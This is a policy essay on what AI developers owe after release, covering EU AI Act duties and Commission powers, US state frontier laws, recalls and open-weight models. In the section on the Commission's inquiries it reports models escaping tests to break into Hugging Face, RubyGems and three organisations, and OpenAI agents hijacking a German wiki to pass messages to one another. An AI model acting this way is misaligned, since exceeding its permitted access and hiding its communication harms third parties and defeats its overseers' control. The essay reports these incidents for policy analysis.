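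Some members of the European Parliament want to try again to pass AI liability rules. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the gaps in the current rules with one of them, the Italian Social Democrat Brando Benifei. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that lawmakers are split and quotes a Green member's remark that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative. Product liability already covers that kind of accident, so a new law would make more difference to people who lose money, privacy or a fair chance at a job because of an AI system.

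## What can regulators require after release?

European product liability law deals only with compensation, but since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission ask the developer of a dangerous general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses, though it doesn't seem to have used these powers yet. In the United States, three states have passed laws on the most advanced models, but the laws mostly require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents.

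### Duties that continue while people use the model

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with systemic risk. *Article 55*, in an annotated edition of the Act, defines this as a risk that is specific to the most capable models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. The impact may come from the number of people a model reaches or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add other models. The leading companies passed that threshold years ago.

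*Article 55* requires the developer of such a model to test it, secure it against theft, and assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use. Because the list includes use, the duty continues after release. It should also cover any danger that scaffolding adds later.

The developer must also keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay". The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

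- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A single death can be enough to require a serious incident report under the EU AI Act. The Commission has published a template for these reports and says that filing one isn't an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That should reassure company lawyers, though an injured person may still try to obtain the report as evidence.

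These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. For models already on the market by then, *Article 111* gives developers until 2 August 2027. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so OpenAI has until the 2027 deadline to make it comply, if it still offers the model. The Commission treats further training by the same developer as part of the same model's life, so a company could presumably update an old model several times and keep the later deadline. This is strange for rules about what a company learns after release, because a company has had the most time to learn about its oldest models.

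### What the Commission can demand

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, prefers to start with technical dialogues with developers, which the Commission calls its "first tool of choice". If these don't work, the Office can demand documents under Article 91. It can also evaluate the model under Article 92, with help from independent experts and access to the source code if necessary.

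Article 93 of the EU AI Act gives the European Commission the strongest powers. The Commission may request that a developer comply with its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". If the developer offers commitments during talks with the Commission, the Commission can make them binding.

A developer that ignores a request can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). For a company with €40 billion in sales, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. The Act doesn't add a daily penalty for general-purpose models, so a very rich company could in theory pay the fine and keep supplying the model. That seems unlikely, since the Commission could presumably fine it again.

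The Commission can request measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the article requires only that a request for withdrawal, a much more drastic step, be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect good evidence, because EU law generally requires official measures to be proportionate.

Withdrawal may also be less effective than it seems. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, says in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) that a company can simply say it has shut the model down and is using a different one. He wants regulators to specify what they could require instead, such as cutting a model off from the internet until its developer has fixed the problem.

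### What changed in 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027 or August 2028. It did not change the duties, powers, fines and transition period described above. Steptoe, a law firm, likewise advises that the obligations for general-purpose models haven't been deferred. The regulation also made two additions that matter after release.

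The AI Office now has sole responsibility for supervising most products that a developer builds on its own model, such as ChatGPT, as well as AI that is part of a very large platform such as X. It can order a company to withdraw such a system, whereas it can only request the withdrawal of a model. It can also inspect offices in the EU, require a company to keep its data, and impose daily penalties. However, an order must be based on a breach of the AI Act or a recognised risk, and few of the Act's rules on systems apply to an ordinary chatbot.

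The other addition is a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Many systems can be made to do this although nobody designed them to. Supplying such a system is illegal only if these images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent them and "to correct observed or reported misuse".

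A company can break this law by failing to act on what it learns after release. If the ban had been in force and xAI had left Grok's image editing as it was in early January 2026, the company would have had great difficulty defending itself. Under the recitals, what a company has to do depends on how it distributes its system. One that runs a web service may have to follow up reports of misuse, while one that publishes open-source software has to do what is reasonable for that kind of release. The ban creates the clearest post-release duty in the Act, but it covers only one kind of harm.

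### The Code of Practice

The Act doesn't explain how a developer should assess and mitigate risk. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, provides the details. Its chapter on safety and security is voluntary, but a company that signs can use it to show that it complies with Article 55. A company that doesn't sign must show this another way. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, while Meta declined in 2025.

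After release, a signatory has to keep collecting information about how people use and misuse its model. The Code suggests user feedback, rewards for people who report flaws, analysis of logs that protects privacy, and monitoring of public forums. The signatory also has to give some independent evaluators free access to the model. It must reassess the risks if something undermines its earlier conclusion that they were acceptable, such as a serious incident, a near miss, or new tools that make the model more capable. For its most capable models, it normally has to update its report to the AI Office at least every six months. These requirements partly address the complaint in *Audit the Scaffold* that companies retest mainly after a training run.

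If the risks are no longer acceptable, the company has to add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The company judges whether risks are acceptable by criteria it wrote, which the AI Office can challenge.

The Code also puts numbers on "without undue delay". The time runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

| What happened | First report due within |
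|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the matter is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that these reports go to regulators, not the public. It also agrees with OpenAI that there is a gap, because a model may behave in ways its developer never intended without causing a security breach or any measurable harm.

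In the invented timeline with the harmful doses of medicine, nobody has been hurt by day 90, so there is probably no serious incident to report. If someone goes to hospital on day 120 and the developer learns why the next day, its report is due by day 136. The reporting rule would not have made the developer act between day 90 and day 120. The duties to monitor and reduce risk might have, but only if bad medical advice counts as a systemic risk. The Code requires every signatory to consider four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. Bad medical advice isn't among them, though a developer could hardly ignore a danger to public health if millions of people were asking about their medicines.

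### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first inquiries concern incidents during testing. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during a test and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, following a report by Euronews). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the first requests to developers of the most advanced models covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

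Bloomberg's sources said formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a Commission spokesperson who would confirm only that officials were assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the Commission had sent requests to over 30 companies by 1 September, though Nemko, which sells compliance services, describes those as a separate set about copyright.

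OpenAI's reporting is also in question. According to Soares, the Commission has admitted that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki for two months, wrote roughly 18,000 posts and used it to pass messages to one another. The Commission received a report about this incident, but according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, a spokesperson wouldn't say when. The date matters because the incident happened in the spring and OpenAI confirmed it publicly on 5 September.

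It isn't clear whether the EU AI Act covers what happens during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the cases as a test of this question. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act applies to developers that place general-purpose models on the EU market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, which makes it awkward to apply to something that isn't yet a product.

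The Commission replies that the duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. The text gives this some support, since Article 55 mentions risks from a model's development and the exclusion for research doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions. A company could answer that "testing in real-world conditions" means a planned trial, not an accidental escape. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also gives models with systemic risk no exception for purely internal use, but this concerns models that a company has built into a working system, and a test model may not be part of one.

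The Commission's argument looks strong for a model that was already on sale when the test went wrong, because the exclusion covers only work before release. It is much weaker for an experimental model that the company never meant to sell, especially if every computer involved was in America. For harm from released models, the dispute may therefore matter less than the AI Office's capacity. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers began.

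### California, New York and Illinois

American law has no equivalent of Article 93. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act (*New York RAISE Act*, The Paypers, 2026) and Illinois's SB 315 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Morrison Foerster, 2026) take effect at the start of 2027. All three are aimed at large frontier developers, meaning big companies that train the most advanced models.

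| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Large frontier developers |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 72 hours | Similar duty |
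| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Civil penalties |
| Independent audits | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Can an official order a model withdrawn? | No | No | Apparently not |
| Can victims sue under the law? | No | No | Apparently not |

New York's deadline is much shorter than California's, but what counts as an incident matters more than the deadline. California requires a report in four situations:

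1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk causes harm. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

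The patient with the wrong dose doesn't fit any of these, and neither does a teenager who dies by suicide after months of talking to a chatbot. In Europe, a developer that learned its model had contributed to such a death would probably have ten days to report it. New York's amended law closely follows California's, so its 72-hour reporting deadline will rarely apply to the harms in the current lawsuits. The laws may not even cover the incidents that worry the Commission. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, wants legislators to expand the laws for that reason.

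SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, so the company largely decides what it has promised. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported in February that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, and that the group said OpenAI hadn't put them in place. OpenAI said the group had misread the framework, but conceded that its wording was ambiguous. If a company can benefit from its own vague drafting, it has little reason to write clearly. An annual audit like the one in Illinois might help, because an outsider would have to interpret the framework before a dispute arises.

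None of these laws was written to take a model off the market. The RAISE Act came closest. The version New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban. A state attorney general could still ask a court for an order under another law. An injured person can also bring an ordinary tort claim and cite a developer's breach of its safety framework as evidence of carelessness.

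The federal government has no standing power of this kind either, which may be why it used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026. OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026) describes a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down or slow dangerous models. If a statute set out the power, companies would at least know in advance who can use it and on what grounds.

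### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and a group of companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The White House announced the first deadlines on 3 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

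The auditors will therefore start work before the standards exist, so they may begin by helping to define what they are checking. If the standards require companies to monitor released models and respond to misuse, the Accord could achieve more than SB 53. If they cover only how a company organises its safety staff, they will make little difference to users. Nobody can fine a company under the Accord for missing a deadline, but a company that advertises its audits and then doesn't carry them out could face a deception claim like the ones several states have brought against OpenAI.

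### Recalls in other industries

Regulators of older products have very different powers over recalls. America's car regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can order a manufacturer to tell owners about a safety defect and repair it free of charge. It rarely needs to, because a manufacturer that finds such a defect must report it within five working days and normally starts the recall itself.

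For most medicines, the Food and Drug Administration can only ask for a recall, although it can order one for medical devices and some biological products, such as vaccines. Companies nearly always agree, because the agency can withdraw its approval of a drug or go to court to have the stock seized. Article 93 of the EU AI Act also relies on requests, and a company that refuses can be fined, but an AI model has no approval for regulators to withdraw.

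The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which covers goods such as toys and heaters, can order a company to repair or replace a dangerous product or refund the price. But if the company refuses to do so voluntarily, the agency must usually hold a formal hearing before issuing the order. Its case against Amazon over products that included faulty carbon monoxide detectors began in July 2021, and the final order came in January 2025. Most AI models would be obsolete before a case that long ended. A recall power over AI would need to let the regulator act within days, with a review of the decision afterwards.

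A recall can be carried out through a remote software update. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because its Autosteer feature might not do enough to keep drivers paying attention. Tesla disagreed with the analysis by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, but sent the cars an update with more prominent warnings. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the update was adequate, because some updated cars had crashed. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the fix and could easily reverse it.

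OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o was technically much like Tesla's software recall, but easier, because OpenAI could change the model for everyone without asking them. However, Tesla had to file a description of the defect with a regulator, notify owners and report how many cars had received the fix, and the regulator could test the result. OpenAI published its account of the faulty update voluntarily, and no American agency was responsible for checking that the older version was safe.

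## Who is responsible once a model's weights can be downloaded?

A developer that has published a model's weights can no longer fix every copy overnight, the way OpenAI fixed GPT-4o. It remains responsible for the decision to publish, and it can still warn people, release a better version and stop distributing the old one. But whoever runs a copy now controls its logs and filters and can shut it down, and should take on the duties that come with that control.

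### Why nobody can recall the weights

A downloaded model can run without an internet connection and needn't send anything back to the developer. Whoever has it can pass on copies, altered or not, under a different name. A carmaker can organise a recall because every car has a serial number and most have a registered owner, but nobody keeps a register of who has copies of a model.

Removing a downloaded model's safeguards costs very little compared with training a model. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 models with their safeguards removed on the sharing site Hugging Face. Other users had repackaged each one 2.4 times on average, so deleting the original upload no longer removes the model.

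This matters more as open-weight models become more capable. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which the Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI* (2026) called the world's leading open-weight model. By September a model from another Chinese company, Zhipu (also known as Z.AI), could build complete cyberattack tools by itself. An American developer rated it about as good at this as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published these findings in a joint report in November. The American developer competes with Zhipu, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology also called the model the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks at the time. Because its weights can be downloaded, nobody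 could switch off Zhipu's model the way Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within five hours of a government order.

### What happened when Runway withdrew Stable Diffusion 1.5

Runway, a New York company, published the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2022. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION, the database used to train the model, contained links to sexual images of children. People were already using similar image generators to make new abuse images. LAION's owners took the database down at once, but Runway left the model on Hugging Face for another eight months.

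Runway removed the model on 29 August 2024. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* quotes the company's explanation that this was a "planned deprecation" of models nobody was actively maintaining. But David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, had asked Runway only days earlier why the model was still public.

Copies of the model remained available after its removal. The next day, the sharing site Civitai still offered the model and hundreds of others derived from it, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Civitai said it would take the model down only if there was evidence of misuse. In July 2025, a user called aki0327 complained on Hugging Face's forum that the download page was gone, and someone replied with a link to another page with the same content. Two more copies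 were still on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Their uploaders call one a mirror (flishh, in *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*) and the other an archive (ZXC172, in *Stable Diffusion v1.5*).

Nobody seems to have measured whether fewer people used the model afterwards. Runway is easier to criticise for the delay than for the surviving copies, because even in December 2023 it couldn't have recalled the existing copies, but it could have stopped supplying new ones. Hugging Face recorded more than 6 million downloads in the last month, though that figure probably includes many repeat downloads.

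### What the developer can still do

A warning is easy to publish, but it only helps people who know they are using the model. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot, and the public learned this only when an independent developer figured it out. If Moonshot had published a warning before then, Cursor's customers would have had no reason to read it. A warning also does little to stop deliberate misuse. The documentation for Stable Diffusion 1.5 said the model was for research only and listed impersonating people without their consent as misuse.

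Warnings about an open-weight model can also help attackers, because anyone who reads about a flaw can exploit it in every copy that nobody has updated. The developer of a hosted model can avoid this by repairing the flaw before describing it in public. For an open-weight model, it would usually make sense for the developer to tell the largest deployers privately before warning the public.

Releasing a safer version of a model helps users who want to avoid harm. A company whose assistant recommends harmful doses of medicine, for example, has good reason to switch. Someone who wants the dangerous capability will keep the old version, and Bengio and colleagues point out that other users may not adopt updates either. Stability AI, which had paid for Stable Diffusion 1.5's training, released later versions with filtered training data and other safeguards, but version 1.5 was still the most popular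 image generator on Hugging Face when Runway removed it.

A developer can also change its licence, as Stability AI did in July 2025 when it prohibited people from using its models to make sexually explicit images. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that Civitai would remove Stability AI's core models from its own image generator, but people could still download them. The change removed a convenient way to use the models, which matters because many people can't or won't run a model themselves. It had no effect on copies that people already had, and a developer must find out who is breaking its terms before it can enforce them against those people.

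Asking hosting sites to remove copies has similar limits. Casper and colleagues note that large sites can struggle to identify the models that break their rules. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that when Civitai deleted models that imitate real people, a group of users uploaded them again to Hugging Face under names that hid their purpose. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that they were still there more than a week after that article. Bengio and colleagues expect removal to deter only casual users. Deterring them can still be worthwhile, because a teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate may well give up if the first search finds nothing.

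Finally, the developer can help people at risk to defend themselves. A developer whose model is good at finding software flaws can run it on widely used programs and report the flaws to the maintainers. The developer of an image generator can supply tools that detect its images. This is the only one of these steps that can protect people from copies the developer can't reach, but it is expensive and often slow. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes a way to start earlier, in which operators of critical infrastructure get a powerful model before the public does and use the time to repair their systems.

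Help that comes late may not be enough. Over a few days in late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public accounts cited in the House report, the attacker used an open-source security-testing tool running on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

### How hard would Chinese models be to remove from American companies?

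The House report is mainly about American dependence on China, but it also contains evidence on what it takes to replace an open-weight model. Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican committee chairmen who wrote it, compare the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen predict removing Chinese models would likewise take years and cost taxpayers billions. They expect it to be harder in one respect, because a company can rename a model and build it into other products, while network equipment stays where it was installed.

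The companies' answers to the committees are less alarming. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. DoorDash estimated that replacing one of them, part of a larger system, could take six months, but it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

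DoorDash has capable engineers and knows which models it runs. A small hospital that buys software with an unnamed model inside is in a much worse position, and the comparison with Huawei suits it better. The chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials", which would help buyers identify the models in a product. This seems a good idea whatever country a model comes from, because warnings and safer versions would reach more of the people who need them.

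The chairmen also want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. These proposals would mostly require action from American deployers and their suppliers, presumably because Congress has little power over developers in China. They would not affect copies held by others, so a criminal could still run Zhipu's model even if every American company stopped using it.

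### The modifier, the hosting site and the deployer

Suppose the developer in the invented timeline publishes its weights on day 0. On day 20 someone removes the safeguards and uploads the altered model to a hosting site. On day 60 the site receives a detailed complaint about the model and does nothing. On day 80 a company builds a companion app on the altered model, and on day 120 the app encourages a user to harm himself.

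The company behind the app bears most of the responsibility. It chose a model without safeguards, offered it to the public and could have monitored the conversations. Airbnb has similar control, though its use is much more ordinary. It runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, which help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. If one of the models started giving dangerous advice, Airbnb could add a filter or switch it off the same day, but Alibaba couldn't.

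The person who removed the safeguards deliberately made this kind of harm more likely, and shares the blame even if they had never heard of the app. Someone who accidentally weakened the safeguards by retraining the model on harmless data would deserve much less blame, though they should have tested the result before sharing it.

The hosting site can't inspect everything people upload, but from day 60 it knew about this model and kept supplying it. Some sites also run models for visitors. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) describes how Hugging Face lets visitors generate images with certain models on its own pages. The paper suggests that Hugging Face could then count as both the provider and the deployer of the system under the EU's AI Act, even though the uploader controls the model. A site that runs a model for visitors has more responsibility than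 one that only stores it, because it can see how visitors use the model and stop them.

The original developer's responsibility depends mainly on whether it was reasonable to publish the weights on day 0, given that it should have expected somebody to remove the safeguards. If it learned about the altered model on day 90, it should also have written to the hosting site and the app company, which would have taken an hour or two. Its responsibility is greater when there is no modifier or deployer to share the blame, as in Ramakrishnan's hypothetical case of a teenager who downloads a model and harms himself at its prompting because the developer hadn't tested it properly.

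*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar principle for AI used for hacking. The researchers think the duty to assess a system should fall on whoever controls it, shapes its behaviour and can foresee what it will do. This is often the person who builds the scaffolding around the model, who doesn't clearly fit any of the roles in the AI Act. In the South Korean case, the toolmakers had done more than DeepSeek to decide how the model would be used against a network, although tools for testing a network's defences also have legitimate uses.

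It can even be unclear who the original developer is. Runway created Stable Diffusion 1.5, and Stability AI paid for the computing power. When asked about it for an IEEE Spectrum article, Stability AI emphasised that it had neither released nor maintained that version, and Runway didn't reply.

### European exemptions and an American model bill

The European Union's product liability directive and AI Act both make allowances for open models. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, which the advocacy group Future of Life Institute drafted for American states to adopt, makes almost none.

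| | Product liability directive | AI Act | Model bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| When is an open model exempt? | When it is free and open-source, and its supply isn't part of a commercial activity | From some duties, if it has an open licence and public weights and poses no systemic risk | Never, if it is a frontier model |
| Who answers for an altered copy? | Usually whoever substantially modified it and then supplied it | Whoever altered it, but normally only after very extensive retraining | The original developer, unless it proves that an unforeseeable alteration caused the harm |
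| What about a hosting site? | Possibly liable if it can't name a responsible company in the EU | No duty merely for hosting a general-purpose model | Liable together with the others if it contributed to the harm |

A developer that gives a model away isn't automatically exempt from the directive, because supply "free of charge" can still be commercial under Article 4(7). A company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid services is probably covered, while a university that posts a model for other researchers is probably exempt. If a deployer builds an exempt model into a commercial product, the deployer, not the original developer, is liable for the model's defects under recital 15.

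An injured person could argue that the original developer of an openly licensed model remains liable for every altered copy. Under Article 8(2), someone who substantially modifies a product becomes its manufacturer only if the change was outside the original manufacturer's control. Article 4(5) counts changes the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" as within that control, and an open licence allows everyone to make changes. A court would probably require more specific consent than a licence granted to everyone, but the text isn't explicit on this.

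The AI Act's exemption is narrower. Article 53(2) excuses developers of qualifying open models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and deployers, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model doesn't qualify if its licence makes large commercial users negotiate separate terms. Some Chinese developers have begun to use such licences, according to the House report.

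Models with systemic risk get no exemption, so a developer that offers one as capable as Zhipu's in Europe should have all the duties to monitor, report and reduce risk. Some of these duties would be nearly impossible to carry out. The developer can't track incidents involving copies it doesn't know about, and if the Commission requested a recall, it could do little more than stop offering downloads.

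Under the model bill, the original developer escapes liability only if someone else made a "substantial alteration". The developer has to prove two things:

1. The change materially altered the model's capabilities, behaviour or risks in a way that the developer couldn't reasonably have foreseen when it released or last updated the model.
2. The change was the proximate cause of the harm.

Routine fine-tuning never ends the developer's status as the model's legal manufacturer, and neither does any change that the developer "knew or should have known the release would enable". Every developer knows that people remove safeguards from open-weight models. So the developer of a powerful open-weight model would almost always remain its legal manufacturer, no matter how many people had altered it.

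The injured person would still have to show that the model was defective. But the bill would have courts consider whether safeguards are reasonably robust against removal by fine-tuning, and nobody yet knows how to make safeguards that robust. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls methods for reducing the risks of open-weight models immature. Courts could therefore read the bill as making nearly every powerful open-weight model defective, or as requiring only that a developer use the best methods available.

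Foreseeability seems a better test than commercial activity, because a model from a charity can hurt people just as badly as one from a company. But a developer shouldn't be liable just because it foresaw that people would alter its model. It is fairer to ask whether publishing the model was reasonable given what the developer knew about those alterations. American negligence law already uses a test of this kind, and Ramakrishnan notes that it can apply to a non-commercial release even where product liability doesn't.

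### Does losing control end the developer's responsibility?

Lack of control is a good defence for a developer accused of failing to stop a particular copy on day 120, but it is not a good defence for the decision to publish. If giving up control removed all responsibility, a company could avoid the duties that come with hosting a dangerous model by publishing the weights instead.

The opposing view is that a developer should take more care before a step it can't reverse. Suppose testing leaves a 2% chance that a model has an unnoticed capability that would cause $10 million of harm a month. If the developer hosts the model and needs a month to find and fix the problem, the expected harm is $200,000. If it publishes the weights and the harm continues for three years, the expected harm is $7.2 million. The same test results might therefore justify hosting the model but not publishing its weights.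 These figures are invented, and the difference would shrink if defences improved quickly or criminals could get the same capability elsewhere.

A developer can take more care by hosting a model for several months before publishing its weights. This would show how people use the model while the developer could still respond. It wouldn't reveal everything people can do once they remove the safeguards, so the developer should also test a copy without them. The developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, which is more robust than some other methods, according to the 2025 update.

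All this has to be weighed against the benefits of open models. Researchers outside the large companies often need the weights to study how a model works, including whether it is safe. A business can run an open model on its own servers and keep its customers' data there. Ramakrishnan adds that open models may prevent a few companies from controlling the technology, though they may also help hostile governments. Users also benefit because nobody can recall the weights. A company that had downloaded Fable 5 wouldn't have lost it on a Friday evening, and people who loved GPT-4o could have kept it if they had downloaded the weights.

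Many of these benefits go to people who pay the developer nothing. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they hadn't paid any of the Chinese developers whose models they use. If a developer had to pay for all the harm its model caused while others enjoyed most of the benefits, it would have reason to keep even a fairly safe model to itself. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability partly because a court can consider such benefits when deciding whether a release was reasonable.

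The Washington Examiner reported in July 2026 that the White House and Congress were considering proposals to ban or severely limit open-weight models, and that most of Silicon Valley opposed them. A general ban would be hard to justify, because a small translation model offers many of these benefits and could do little damage. A model that can build working cyberattack tools by itself needs far more testing before anyone publishes it, and a developer that skips the testing can't later use its lack of control over the copies as an excuse.

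## Does it matter that the same capability is available elsewhere?

A developer that hosts its model still controls it, but may argue that using that control would achieve nothing, because anyone it cut off would go to a rival. Companies already use versions of this argument when they set their safeguards and when they object to government orders.

### Three conclusions that people run together

In full, the argument is:

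1. For people who want to do harm, at least one other model within reach is as good as this one.
2. If the developer withdrew its model, most of them would switch.
3. So withdrawal would prevent little harm.
4. Withdrawal would also burden everyone who uses the model properly, and a developer has little duty to impose a large burden for a small benefit.
5. So the developer has little duty to withdraw its model.

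This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the developer isn't to blame for the harm or needn't pay for it, though people often treat it as if it did. Suppose a man at a petrol station says he is going to burn down his neighbour's house, and the attendant sells him a can of petrol. We would still blame the attendant, even though refusing might not have stopped him because there is another station across the road.

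Someone may also have to pay without being to blame. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation* (1910), a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a storm, and the ship battered the dock. Minnesota's highest court thought the crew had acted prudently but made the ship's owner pay for the damage. The crew had deliberately saved the ship at the dock owner's expense, so the case isn't a direct precedent for AI. But a developer could also be right to keep supplying a model and still owe money to the people it hurts.

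The availability of the same capability elsewhere is a much weaker argument against smaller steps than against withdrawal. A narrow filter burdens far fewer people than withdrawal does, so it may be worth adding even if it stops only a few criminals.

The availability of the same capability elsewhere hardly matters when the harm is accidental. Someone who asks a chatbot about their medicines doesn't want wrong doses, and won't switch to a rival because the developer has corrected the errors. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a 2025 policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), points out that such harms grow with the number of people exposed. If one company's chatbot gives dangerous health advice, a second company whose chatbot does the same adds to the harm.

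### Counting the people who would switch

Suppose 1,000 people use a hosted model for fraud, and if the developer withdrew it, 900 would switch to an equally good rival and 100 would give up. Withdrawing the model would stop 100 fraudsters, which may be too few to justify cutting off millions of honest users.

Now suppose there are ten such developers, each with 1,000 fraudsters among its users. Each calculates that withdrawing its model would stop only 100 of them, so all ten keep their models available and 10,000 fraudsters carry on. If all ten withdrew their models, no equally capable model would be left, and they could stop all 10,000, or somewhat fewer if some managed with older tools. The ten separate estimates add up to only 1,000 because each developer assumes that the other nine will keep their models available.

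If the developers withdrew their models one at a time, the first nine would each stop 100 fraudsters and the tenth would stop 9,100, because by then everyone willing to switch would be using its model. Ten companies are unlikely to withdraw all their models over fraud, but the arithmetic is the same if each adds a filter instead.

The result depends on how many people would switch and whether an equally capable open-weight model exists. The last column of this table assumes that one does and that half of those willing to switch could get it running.

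| Share willing to switch | Stopped if one developer withdraws | Stopped if all ten withdraw | Stopped if all ten withdraw but an open-weight rival remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 10,000 | 7,500 |
| 90% | 100 | 10,000 | 5,500 |
| 99% | 10 | 10,000 | 5,050 |

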